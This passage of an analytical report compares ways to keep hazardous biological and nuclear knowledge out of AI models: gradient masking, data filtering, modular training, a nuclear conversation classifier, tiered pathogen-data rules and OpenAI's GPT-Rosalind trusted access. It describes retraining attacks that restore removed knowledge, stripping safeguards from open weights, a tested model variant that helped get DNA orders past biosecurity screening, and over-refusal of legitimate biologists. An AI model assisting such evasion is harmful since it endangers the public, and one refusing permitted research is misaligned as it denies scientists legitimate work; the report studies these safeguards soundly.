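| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The broad filter removed most of the neighbouring knowledge but hardly any more biology than the narrow one. With both filters, the models scored above 100% on general knowledge because they were trained for the usual number of steps, with more general articles in place of the missing ones.

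Shilov and colleagues equate SGTM's loss of general knowledge, relative to an unfiltered model, to a 5% loss of compute in one part of their paper and 6% in another. A developer choosing between SGTM and the narrow filter would compare 95% of the unfiltered model's compute with 110%, which puts SGTM about 14% lower.

On these figures, the narrow filter seems to offer a good trade-off. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might seem practical here, but argue that the largest models learn from very few examples, so the biology that slips past a filter would matter more in those models. That is plausible, but this experiment can't test it. The 1% figure for SGTM is also uncertain because it lies outside the measured range. It comes from extending a curve fitted to four ordinary models, the smallest of which used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute.

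The case for SGTM is that, at any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed military topics instead, with history, biography and transport as the neighbouring subjects.

These results measure how well a model predicts articles, not whether it can answer questions about biology. The researchers checked that SGTM made the model worse at predicting biology words in general, not just very bad at predicting a few. They consider their models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge.

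### How much retraining restores the knowledge

Someone with a model's weights can try to restore the missing biology by training the model further. Shilov and colleagues did this with equal amounts of biology and other text, and stopped when the model predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they included Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU retrains a few layers of a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled activations, while other text is processed much as before.

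| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took two-thirds of that amount of biology text after SGTM and a tenth after RMU. The RMU model had evidently kept most of its biology in a form that was easy to recover.

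SGTM resisted the attack longer than unlearning did, but only about as long as the two filters. Its weaker general knowledge could also explain part of its resistance. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched SGTM's, and repeated the attack. SGTM then lasted about as long as the narrow filter, but it recovered biology knowledge faster at first, which suggests that some of that knowledge had been removed only superficially.

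### The cost of a blurred boundary

Wikipedia's articles already have topic scores, but most web pages don't, so developers usually have to build a system to sort them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each. For their protected class, they used a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, represented by 24,453 scientific papers that accompany the WMDP questions.

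Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted 6,178 technical terms from the papers, including "filoviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". The system's first stage flagged any document with at least two of these terms. The developer could then delete every flagged document or send them to the second stage, a classifier that was a version of the language model ModernBERT.

Shilov and colleagues cite this work as an example of imprecise filtering. They write that its classifier had 44% precision at 98% recall and led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. Those figures are correct, but they are for the keyword list that the classifier was supposed to correct.

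Probably more than 56 of every 100 documents the keyword list removed from the real training data were harmless. That figure assumes the same precision as on the test set, where 36% of documents were protected, and protected documents must be far rarer on the web. O'Brien and colleagues provide the numbers for a better estimate. Llama classified about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and placed only 11% in the protected class. The list removed 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set, or about 35 million. Going by Llama's classifications, around 30 million of those were harmless.

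The classifier was far more selective at a threshold of 0.5, where the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the documents, or about one in nine of those the list flagged. This is close to Llama's 11%, though the classifier had partly learned from Llama's judgements. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, so they set the threshold at 0.0105 for their main tests. At that setting, the system deleted a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. They released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold but didn't include it in those tests, so it is unclear how much protected knowledge remains after more precise filtering.

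The results below are percentages. Training had a long main stage and a short final stage with more scientific text, and the filters could differ between the two. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt listed all four options. In the completion test, the model scored each answer separately, which makes guessing by elimination harder. Random guessing would score 25% on either test. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

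| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Protected knowledge, multiple choice | Protected knowledge, completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Adding the classifier saved many documents from removal and barely changed how much protected knowledge the models had. In the final stage, the share of documents removed fell from 9.36% to 4.96%. The higher general scores come mostly from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, so they may not mean much.

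O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. But removing too much biology would mainly reduce the model's knowledge of harmless biology, which the average score across the four general tests barely measures. Only four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, one of those tests, relate to biology.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the protected papers. According to O'Brien and colleagues, such training usually defeats other safeguards within a few hundred steps. They concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, since their attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to create.

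Filtering can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge. When the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

A developer could also remove single words or passages instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). For the same loss of medical ability, this harmed other abilities less than removing documents did. Their largest filtered models would have needed 7,000 times as much compute to reach the medical performance of an unfiltered model. They also found that filtering can tolerate wrong labels if the model trains for long enough, which weakens one of the main arguments for SGTM.

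### Keeping the biology for authorised users

A developer can keep the reserved weights instead of deleting them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a single training run could produce two models: a complete one for people such as medical researchers and biosecurity specialists, and one without biology for everyone else. They describe their results on this as early.

The version of SGTM in the main tests would serve authorised users badly. Even with the reserved weights on, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The labelled biology articles had changed less than 2% of the weights, apparently too few for the model to learn the subject properly.

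A looser version reserved four times as many hidden units and also let biology text change some shared weights. With the reserved weights on, it performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute. After the developer turned them off, its remaining biology knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, compared with about 5% for the filters. In these tests, improving answers for authorised users also left more biology knowledge available to everyone else.

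O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement for models that run on the developer's own servers. The developer could filter the subject out of the training data and let trusted users' requests draw on a separate database. The model's ability to use knowledge supplied to it, otherwise a weakness of filtering, would then be a way to grant access. As with Copilot, though, retrieved documents may not replace a skill learned from a large body of text.

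### Larger models

Shilov and colleagues tested two models that are tiny by current standards, and describe their work as a proof of concept. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Most of the team came from AE Studio, a technology company, but it included two of the SGTM researchers from Anthropic.

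GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. In the main test, these subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Training on restricted text always updates that subject's module, but it updates the shared weights in only a random half of the batches. This looser rule helps the model learn the subject, which was difficult with SGTM, but separates the knowledge less completely.

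With four subjects, an operator can choose among 16 combinations after one training run. Roland and colleagues found that an 800-million-weight GRAM model nearly matched five separately filtered models in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost. Training those five models took five times the compute. LoRA adapters on top of a filtered model did about as well when only one was on, but they got worse when several were on together, as did PermLLM. GRAM's modules didn't interfere with each other in this way.

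Missing labels again made the greatest difference. When half the training text had no label, filtering left the model as good at the restricted subjects, on average, as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for GRAM. GRAM's figure is far above SGTM's 1% for biology, but the two aren't directly comparable. The restricted subjects had only 1% as much text as the general data, and a model can predict much of a virology paper by being good at English and scientific writing.

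GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed restricted knowledge more thoroughly in larger models. The evidence is weaker for the largest models because Roland and colleagues trained each model of 2 billion weights or more only once. Their retraining attack was also mild, using about half a million tokens, while restoring biology after SGTM took 92 million. They expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

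Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which a router chooses among sub-networks as in FlexOlmo, but neither team tested its method on one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) adapts selective gradient masking to this design. Its method moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts while the attention layers and other shared weights stay fixed. It also trains the original experts on general text with the removable ones turned off, so that the hazardous knowledge already in the original experts fades. This step can't erase any hazardous knowledge in the fixed weights.

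Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or hold in the largest models. Anthropic calls the GRAM results preliminary. It hasn't used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

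## Nuclear and pathogen knowledge: classes drawn for public security

A model with no knowledge of biology or nuclear physics couldn't help design a vaccine or explain a reactor to a student. Security officials worry mainly about a small part of each science, and two projects have tried to separate that part from the rest. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, announced a classifier designed to detect conversations about developing such weapons. In 2026, a group of biosecurity researchers proposed restricting some new data about viruses before anyone can train a model on it.

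The protected class in the nuclear case belongs to a public authority that can't publish its criteria, while the one for virus data would belong to a new public board with published rules.

### From classified knowledge to a list of indicators

The people who know best which nuclear questions are dangerous can't openly explain why. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, which meant trying to get it to reveal dangerous information. They worked in a top secret environment, where they could presumably judge the answers against classified knowledge.

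After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, in effect sharing its experts' conclusions without the secrets behind them.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, which it generated from NNSA's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the intended labels.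 Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

### Test scores and real conversations

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) rounded to 96%.

The make-up of the test can be calculated from these three figures. All the errors were misses, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier mislabelled are the same prompts as the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed. Concerning prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts in total, about 220 were concerning and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

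Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about 9% of the time. Even a much lower rate would matter, because most people who discuss nuclear topics have no interest in building a weapon. Suppose Claude has 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and 100 concerning ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag 1,000 harmless conversations and about 95 concerning ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

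Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final scores came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier. If it reused them, the scores are probably too high.

Anthropic then deployed the classifier experimentally on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know that it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well on real traffic, but published no detection or false-alarm rate from the deployment. The red-teamers' prompts are also weak evidence of how well it would catch a patient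 attacker who disguises each question.

Anthropic describes the classifier as part of a system for identifying misuse. A flag doesn't necessarily block the answer, so a false flag may not cause an over-refusal, and a correct flag prevents a leak only if something stops the answer in time.

### The classifier's status in 2026

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic sued in March. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, a judge in California blocked the order later that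 month, but an appeals court in Washington sided with the government on 8 April.

The order didn't prevent Anthropic from running the classifier on its own servers. The greater risk is to its upkeep, because only people with clearances can tell whether the indicators still cover the right things. It is unclear whether NNSA still helps with this. Anthropic lists the classifier among "past projects" on an undated page about working with the Department of Energy, but that may mean only that they had finished building it.

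Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. That part of the plan doesn't depend on Anthropic's own relations with the government.

### Five tiers of pathogen data

The proposal on virus data appeared in *Science* on 5 February 2026 as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with several of the same authors, describes the tiers and the reasoning behind them in detail.

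They are more concerned about models trained on genetic sequences or proteins than about chatbots. Some developers of these models have already left out virus data voluntarily. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was built without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It did poorly on a task involving the genomes of human viruses. Some members of the team then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from such viruses, and it became better at predicting others it hadn't seen. This suggests that such a model's ability to work with viruses depends heavily on its data.

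The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What the data could help a model learn | How researchers would get access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with download logs and limits on volume |
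| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, persist or escape detection | Accredited identity, with hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaked copies |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for a specific use, with a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance, with a secure research environment and the closest monitoring |

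The levels depend on capability, so two datasets about the same virus can fall into different levels. Its genome sequence alone might be BDL-1, while laboratory measurements of how genetic changes affect its spread would be much higher. Classifying data by capability is harder than applying a list of dangerous viruses, a challenge that came up when two of the proposal's authors discussed it with Lawfare.

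The higher levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements will matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this because cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genes alone, but they acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If larger models can do this reliably, the least restricted virus data could be enough, and the tiers would need revision.

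Reports differ on what the proposal's supporters endorsed. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the researchers endorsed the more general principle of data controls, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The endorsement is therefore better evidence of support for controlling some data than of support for these five levels.

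### Who would decide, and who would get access

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules for all scientists, including those in private companies, because many existing US rules apply only to institutions that take government money.

The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the more worrying kinds of experiment. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. These details address complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, whose committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data.

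Researchers using BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that holds the data. They would send in their code, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY, which English health researchers use to analyse patient records, works this way. If someone trained a model there on the most hazardous data, the weights would also have to stay inside because, as Microsoft tells customers of Copilot Tuning, a trained model can amount to a copy of its data.

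Large-scale AI training requires expensive computers, and none of the health systems that Bloomfield and colleagues cite has to support it. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering the running costs. If Congress is slow to act, they suggest that NIH write the first version of the rules.

The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues think existing US policies are too vague in asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They expect the board to replace this wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities, so the hardest part of drawing the boundary is still to be done.

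The political setting also makes restricting access difficult. Axios notes that the Trump administration favours rapid AI development and that its Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets.

### Sorting conversations and sorting datasets

The nuclear classifier sorts conversations by what the user seems to want. The same explanation of a reactor could help with homework or a weapons project, and the rest of the conversation may show which it is. But the classifier has to judge each conversation separately, and a user can hide their purpose or spread the questions over several chats.

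The data tiers require one decision per dataset, made by people who know what the experiment will measure. Nobody has to search for the protected material later among millions of web pages, a task in which the biology filters made many mistakes. But the decision depends on a prediction about what a future model could learn. Researchers can check that prediction properly only by training models with and without the data, and Bloomfield and colleagues call for more such experiments.

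Mistakes with conversations and datasets also have different consequences. A reviewer can clear a conversation that the classifier wrongly flagged, and a missed conversation exposes only what that user obtained. A committee that puts a dataset in too high a tier slows every researcher who needs the data until someone wins an appeal. If the tier is too low and the data goes online, nobody can recall the copies.

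A conversation classifier offers little protection for a model with published weights, because anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says her team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards built into such models. Data controls could still work, since no one can extract knowledge that a model never learned. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these controls might even make publishing weights safer, provided that attackers can't get the data needed for further training.

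### Secret criteria and published criteria

No outsider can check whether NNSA's indicators are well chosen. The agency knows the classified facts, Anthropic has the list of indicators, and the public sees only a few test scores from the two organisations that built the classifier. A student whose coursework is flagged couldn't find out which indicator triggered the flag, and Anthropic described no way to appeal when it announced the classifier.

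There is good reason to keep the classifier's indicators secret, because a published list would show a weapons programme which questions to avoid. That reason does not extend to the results. Without revealing the indicators, Anthropic could publish the number of live conversations the classifier flags and the share of those that reviewers judge harmless, and a cleared expert from outside both organisations could write new test prompts and report only the scores.

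The opposite worry is that published tiers might show someone with bad intentions which data to look for. The current tiers probably reveal little, since the capabilities they cover resemble, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, those that scientists and policymakers have singled out over decades of debate about dual-use research. The finished rules would reveal more, because researchers could follow them only if they named virus families and kinds of data. But knowing that a dataset is restricted is far less useful than having it, and secret rules would leave scientists unable to tell in advance whether their work was covered. Publication therefore seems clearly better for data that laboratories have to classify themselves.

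### Data already online and data needed in an outbreak

Much virus data is already public, and someone could use it to further train a model that was built without it. Evo 2's developers left virus sequences out of its training data, but in an experiment, later training restored some of the missing ability. The proposed rules cover only newly created data, so they wouldn't prevent this.

Supporters reply that the most informative measurements are expensive, require expertise and in many cases haven't been made yet. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) somewhat supports this argument, since it predicts that biological AI tools will keep depending on large datasets. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a senior author of the *Science* article, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where it can be downloaded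 anonymously. The restrictions would therefore do little to limit what models can learn now, and their value depends on how much more dangerous future data will be.

Those measurements could also be the most useful for medicine. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* stresses that biological models need carefully curated, laboratory-tested data to become more accurate, and credits large datasets with speeding up work on pandemic treatments and vaccines.

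*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who admires the proposal, applies it to the events of early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

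The *Science* article allows expert panels to lift restrictions during an outbreak, and the companion paper recommends doing so when an outbreak is significant and ongoing. But in January 2020, nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and a panel might not have met in time. One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when a new virus begins to spread between people, and let a panel restore them for later data. Anything released in the meantime would stay public, so the rule would have to specify which kinds of data the early response needs.

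### Researchers in poorer countries

A trusted research environment could give a small laboratory better computers than it could afford, or shut the laboratory out, depending on fees, internet connections and whom the reviewers trust. A researcher at a little-known university may find it harder to prove their legitimacy than one at Oxford with the same training and purpose. Guerra's advice to define legitimate users precisely would help, because a reviewer with vague criteria is more likely to rely on an institution's reputation.

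Bloomfield and colleagues address cost mainly within the United States, where Congress would fund the shared platform. They also say the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. That would burden countries that had little say in designing the rules. A country could supply virus samples during an outbreak and then have to apply abroad for the data made from them.

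Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, warns that more open approaches to data can also reinforce inequalities. For instance, well-equipped laboratories may be able to use the same public files much sooner than others. Countries are already discussing through the World Health Organization and the Convention on Biological Diversity how to share genomic data and its benefits, and rules for pathogen data could build on those talks.

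Remote access to finished models might help laboratories that can't train their own. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same Virginia academic, describes a plan by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of NTI, a security organisation. The plan balances checks on users against fair access. Under it, a developer could let more people use a biological model by hosting the model and monitoring requests than by vetting everyone who wants the weights. A laboratory would need only an internet connection and approval, but it would depend on a developer, probably in another country, to keep the service running.

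## GPT-Rosalind: opening a whole field to approved organisations

OpenAI already runs a hosted service of this kind. GPT-Rosalind, named after the chemist Rosalind Franklin, is a series of language models for biology and drug discovery, available only to organisations OpenAI has approved. OpenAI is therefore the owner of the protected class, which is roughly the advanced biology that could help either a laboratory or a weapons maker. Approved scientists can get answers about most of it, while everyone else uses OpenAI's general models, which refuse more often. OpenAI first decides which organisations to trust, unlike Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which sorts individual conversations.

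### From a US preview to a worldwide service

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first version on 16 April as a preview for business customers in the United States. Early users included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific. In June, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and accepted applications from other countries. It ended the preview on 11 September and began charging published prices on 5 October. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for universities. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October.

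OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two current tiers of access, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Its customers use the 5.5 model with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for work at the frontier of biology. Its customers can use 5.5 under a different set of safeguards, and a limited number of them can also use GPT-Rosalind-6. Discovery customers have to go through another review to move to Research.

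### What applicants must show and promise

Suppose a small biotechnology company wants to use GPT-Rosalind to design vaccines. An employee with authority to represent the company applies, verifies the organisation and describes the research. During the preview, OpenAI also required a government ID check as part of its *Request access* form, and asked for a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety.

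OpenAI then considers whether the company has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control access. For applicants outside government, it also verifies the business and runs compliance checks to catch fraudulent or untraceable applicants. If the company passes, an owner or administrator of its account accepts the terms and prices, and the company chooses which employees may use the model.

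The head of a laboratory at a US university can apply through the academic plan, which doesn't include the API, the interface for connecting the model to other software. Selected agencies of the US government and its allies can apply separately for public health and biodefence work.

An approved company must limit access to people who need it, give them no more access than their work requires, and remove it when they no longer need it. It can't share its login details or build GPT-Rosalind into a product for outside customers. According to the news site Infobae, a company using GPT-Rosalind-6 must also have a qualified person review the model's output before basing an experiment, a publication or a major decision on it.

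An approved organisation can still misconfigure its own access settings. OpenAI warns administrators that if they turn the model off in one staff role, an employee may still have access through another. This resembles the overshared files in Copilot, since the software would be correctly applying the wrong permissions.

OpenAI runs a separate programme for biologists who use its general models. The contract, in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, gives the company a great deal of control. Customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend or end their access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and may change the terms by posting new ones online.

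### GPT-Rosalind-5.5: further training and fewer refusals

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training its general model, GPT-5.5, further on life-science material. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model should still refuse requests that would help someone build a biological weapon.

The main safeguard is the approval process. OpenAI's widely available models have automatic monitors that can block a dangerous answer as the model writes it, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 does not. OpenAI looks for signs of misuse with classifiers, account information and, in some cases, specialist reviewers, and can then restrict or revoke access. By then the user may already have the answer, so this monitoring is better at stopping repeated leaks than at preventing the first one.

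The further training improved the model's scientific work only modestly. These are the scores in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Linking changes in laboratory procedures to their results | 55.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse on a test of solving problems in virology experiments than both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computation to answer. OpenAI had expected this, because it hadn't trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology. The restricted model was therefore not the company's best at every kind of dangerous biology, and it differed from the other two more in which topics it would discuss than in how well it performed.

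### GPT-Rosalind-6: the weights of the general model

According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the new version uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model at the time, with no added training data or further tuning. OpenAI changed only which requests the model refuses and who may use it.

The scores on scientific work rose sharply:

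| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Genomic data analysis | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks from working scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

OpenAI produced these results itself, using the largest reasoning budget it tried. The scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differ from those it reported in June on what seem to be the same subjects, so the test conditions have probably changed. For the genomics test, OpenAI used a different setup from the one customers get.

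A company deciding whether to apply would learn more from a comparison with Astra, which it could use without joining the Rosalind programme. If the two models have the same weights, GPT-Rosalind-6 should do better mainly on questions that Astra refuses. OpenAI says on its help page that the GPT-Rosalind family has "deeper biological reasoning" than its general models. That may be true of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but it seems unlikely to be true of GPT-Rosalind-6 if that model shares Astra's weights.

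OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can become more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk and refuse a wider range of dual-use requests, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A similar control that relaxed refusals would explain how GPT-Rosalind-6 can refuse less without further training, though this is an inference. SudoLM's medical experiment also used one set of weights, but access depended on a secret key instead of checks on the account.

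Like a conversation classifier, gating of this kind depends on the developer hosting the model.

### Measuring knowledge behind refusals

One of OpenAI's tests measures knowledge that could help someone create a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and hasn't published them. They cover five stages of creating a threat and focus on practical details that people usually learn from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves.

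GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8% of the questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and Astra refused 29.2%. The newest Rosalind model refused about a third as often as Astra, but about five times as often as the version before it. An approved laboratory that switched to the new model could get better answers but also more refusals.

For the accuracy scores, OpenAI took each model's most common response in 32 attempts at a question. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and Astra got 63.3%, with no credit for refusals. Astra's refusal rate was almost 20 percentage points higher, which is more than enough to account for the 15-point gap, so the scores don't show that GPT-Rosalind-6 knows more.

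A model that refuses a question may or may not know the answer. To estimate cautiously how much dangerous knowledge a model has, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0% on this measure.

The adjustment raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score on this test from just under 80% to over 80%. OpenAI treats 80% as a sign of "High" capability, the level below "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, its system for judging severe risks. After such adjustments, the model passed the thresholds on three of the four biological tests, and OpenAI classified it as High for biological and chemical risks.

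The 9.4% of refusals and the 78.3% of correct answers add up to 87.7%, more than 85.0%, probably because the refusal rate counts individual attempts while the accuracy scores use the most common response to each question. If the model refuses a question in 10 of its 32 attempts and answers correctly in the other 22, the 10 refusals raise the refusal rate even though the question already counts as correct.

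The smallest test that could produce all three accuracy scores has 60 questions. On a test of that size, GPT-Rosalind-6 would have got 47 right, or 51 with refusals counted as correct, and Astra would have got 38. The adjustment for refusals would then depend on four questions.

Counting refusals as correct gives an upper estimate, which becomes less informative as a model refuses more questions. A model that refused every question would score 100%, even if it could not answer any biology question correctly.

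### Testing one model with different safeguards

A more direct method is to test a version with its safeguards removed. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, did this with Astra's successor, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026 (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). SecureBio received several variants built on the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights).

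One test asked the model to get DNA orders past the screening that companies use to catch dangerous sequences. The variants behaved very differently:

| Safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | 100% |
| Biological classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| No biological safeguards | 0% |

With the classifiers off, earlier models refused every request in this test, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with ways to avoid detection. SecureBio points out that a user could apply the same methods to a dangerous sequence.

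SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied the updated variant before the public release. A model's built-in refusals can evidently weaken from one version to the next. Testing the full production system would not have revealed this, because its classifiers blocked every request anyway.

This is a particular concern for trusted access. SecureBio warns that a developer might turn off the classifiers for trusted users, leaving the model's own refusals as an important remaining barrier. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 already works without real-time blocking, so its safety depends heavily on its own refusals and on OpenAI having approved the right people. SecureBio didn't test a Rosalind model, so its result doesn't show that GPT-Rosalind has the same weakness.

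### Scientists who are refused

Many legitimate biologists will never join the Rosalind programme, so the general model's limits will still apply to them. Astra's 29.2% refusal rate doesn't show how often it refuses these biologists, because it was measured on questions about creating biological threats, some of which OpenAI presumably wanted it to refuse. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless questions from real research. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than the previous model, but this is a general finding and may not hold for virology.

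The boundary for flagged users could cause over-refusals that are harder to notice. An automatic system might mistakenly flag a doctoral student who asks many questions about how viruses spread. Astra would then refuse more of her dual-use questions than other people's. She might assume that everyone gets the same refusals, and OpenAI's overview describes no way to check or challenge a flag.

Applying for GPT-Rosalind is also easier for some researchers than others. Moderna already has compliance staff and security teams, but a company of four people might have to create procedures just for the application. The academic plan covers only universities in the United States, so a laboratory in Kenya or Germany would need to apply under a business agreement. Even in the United States, approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to the rest of its university.

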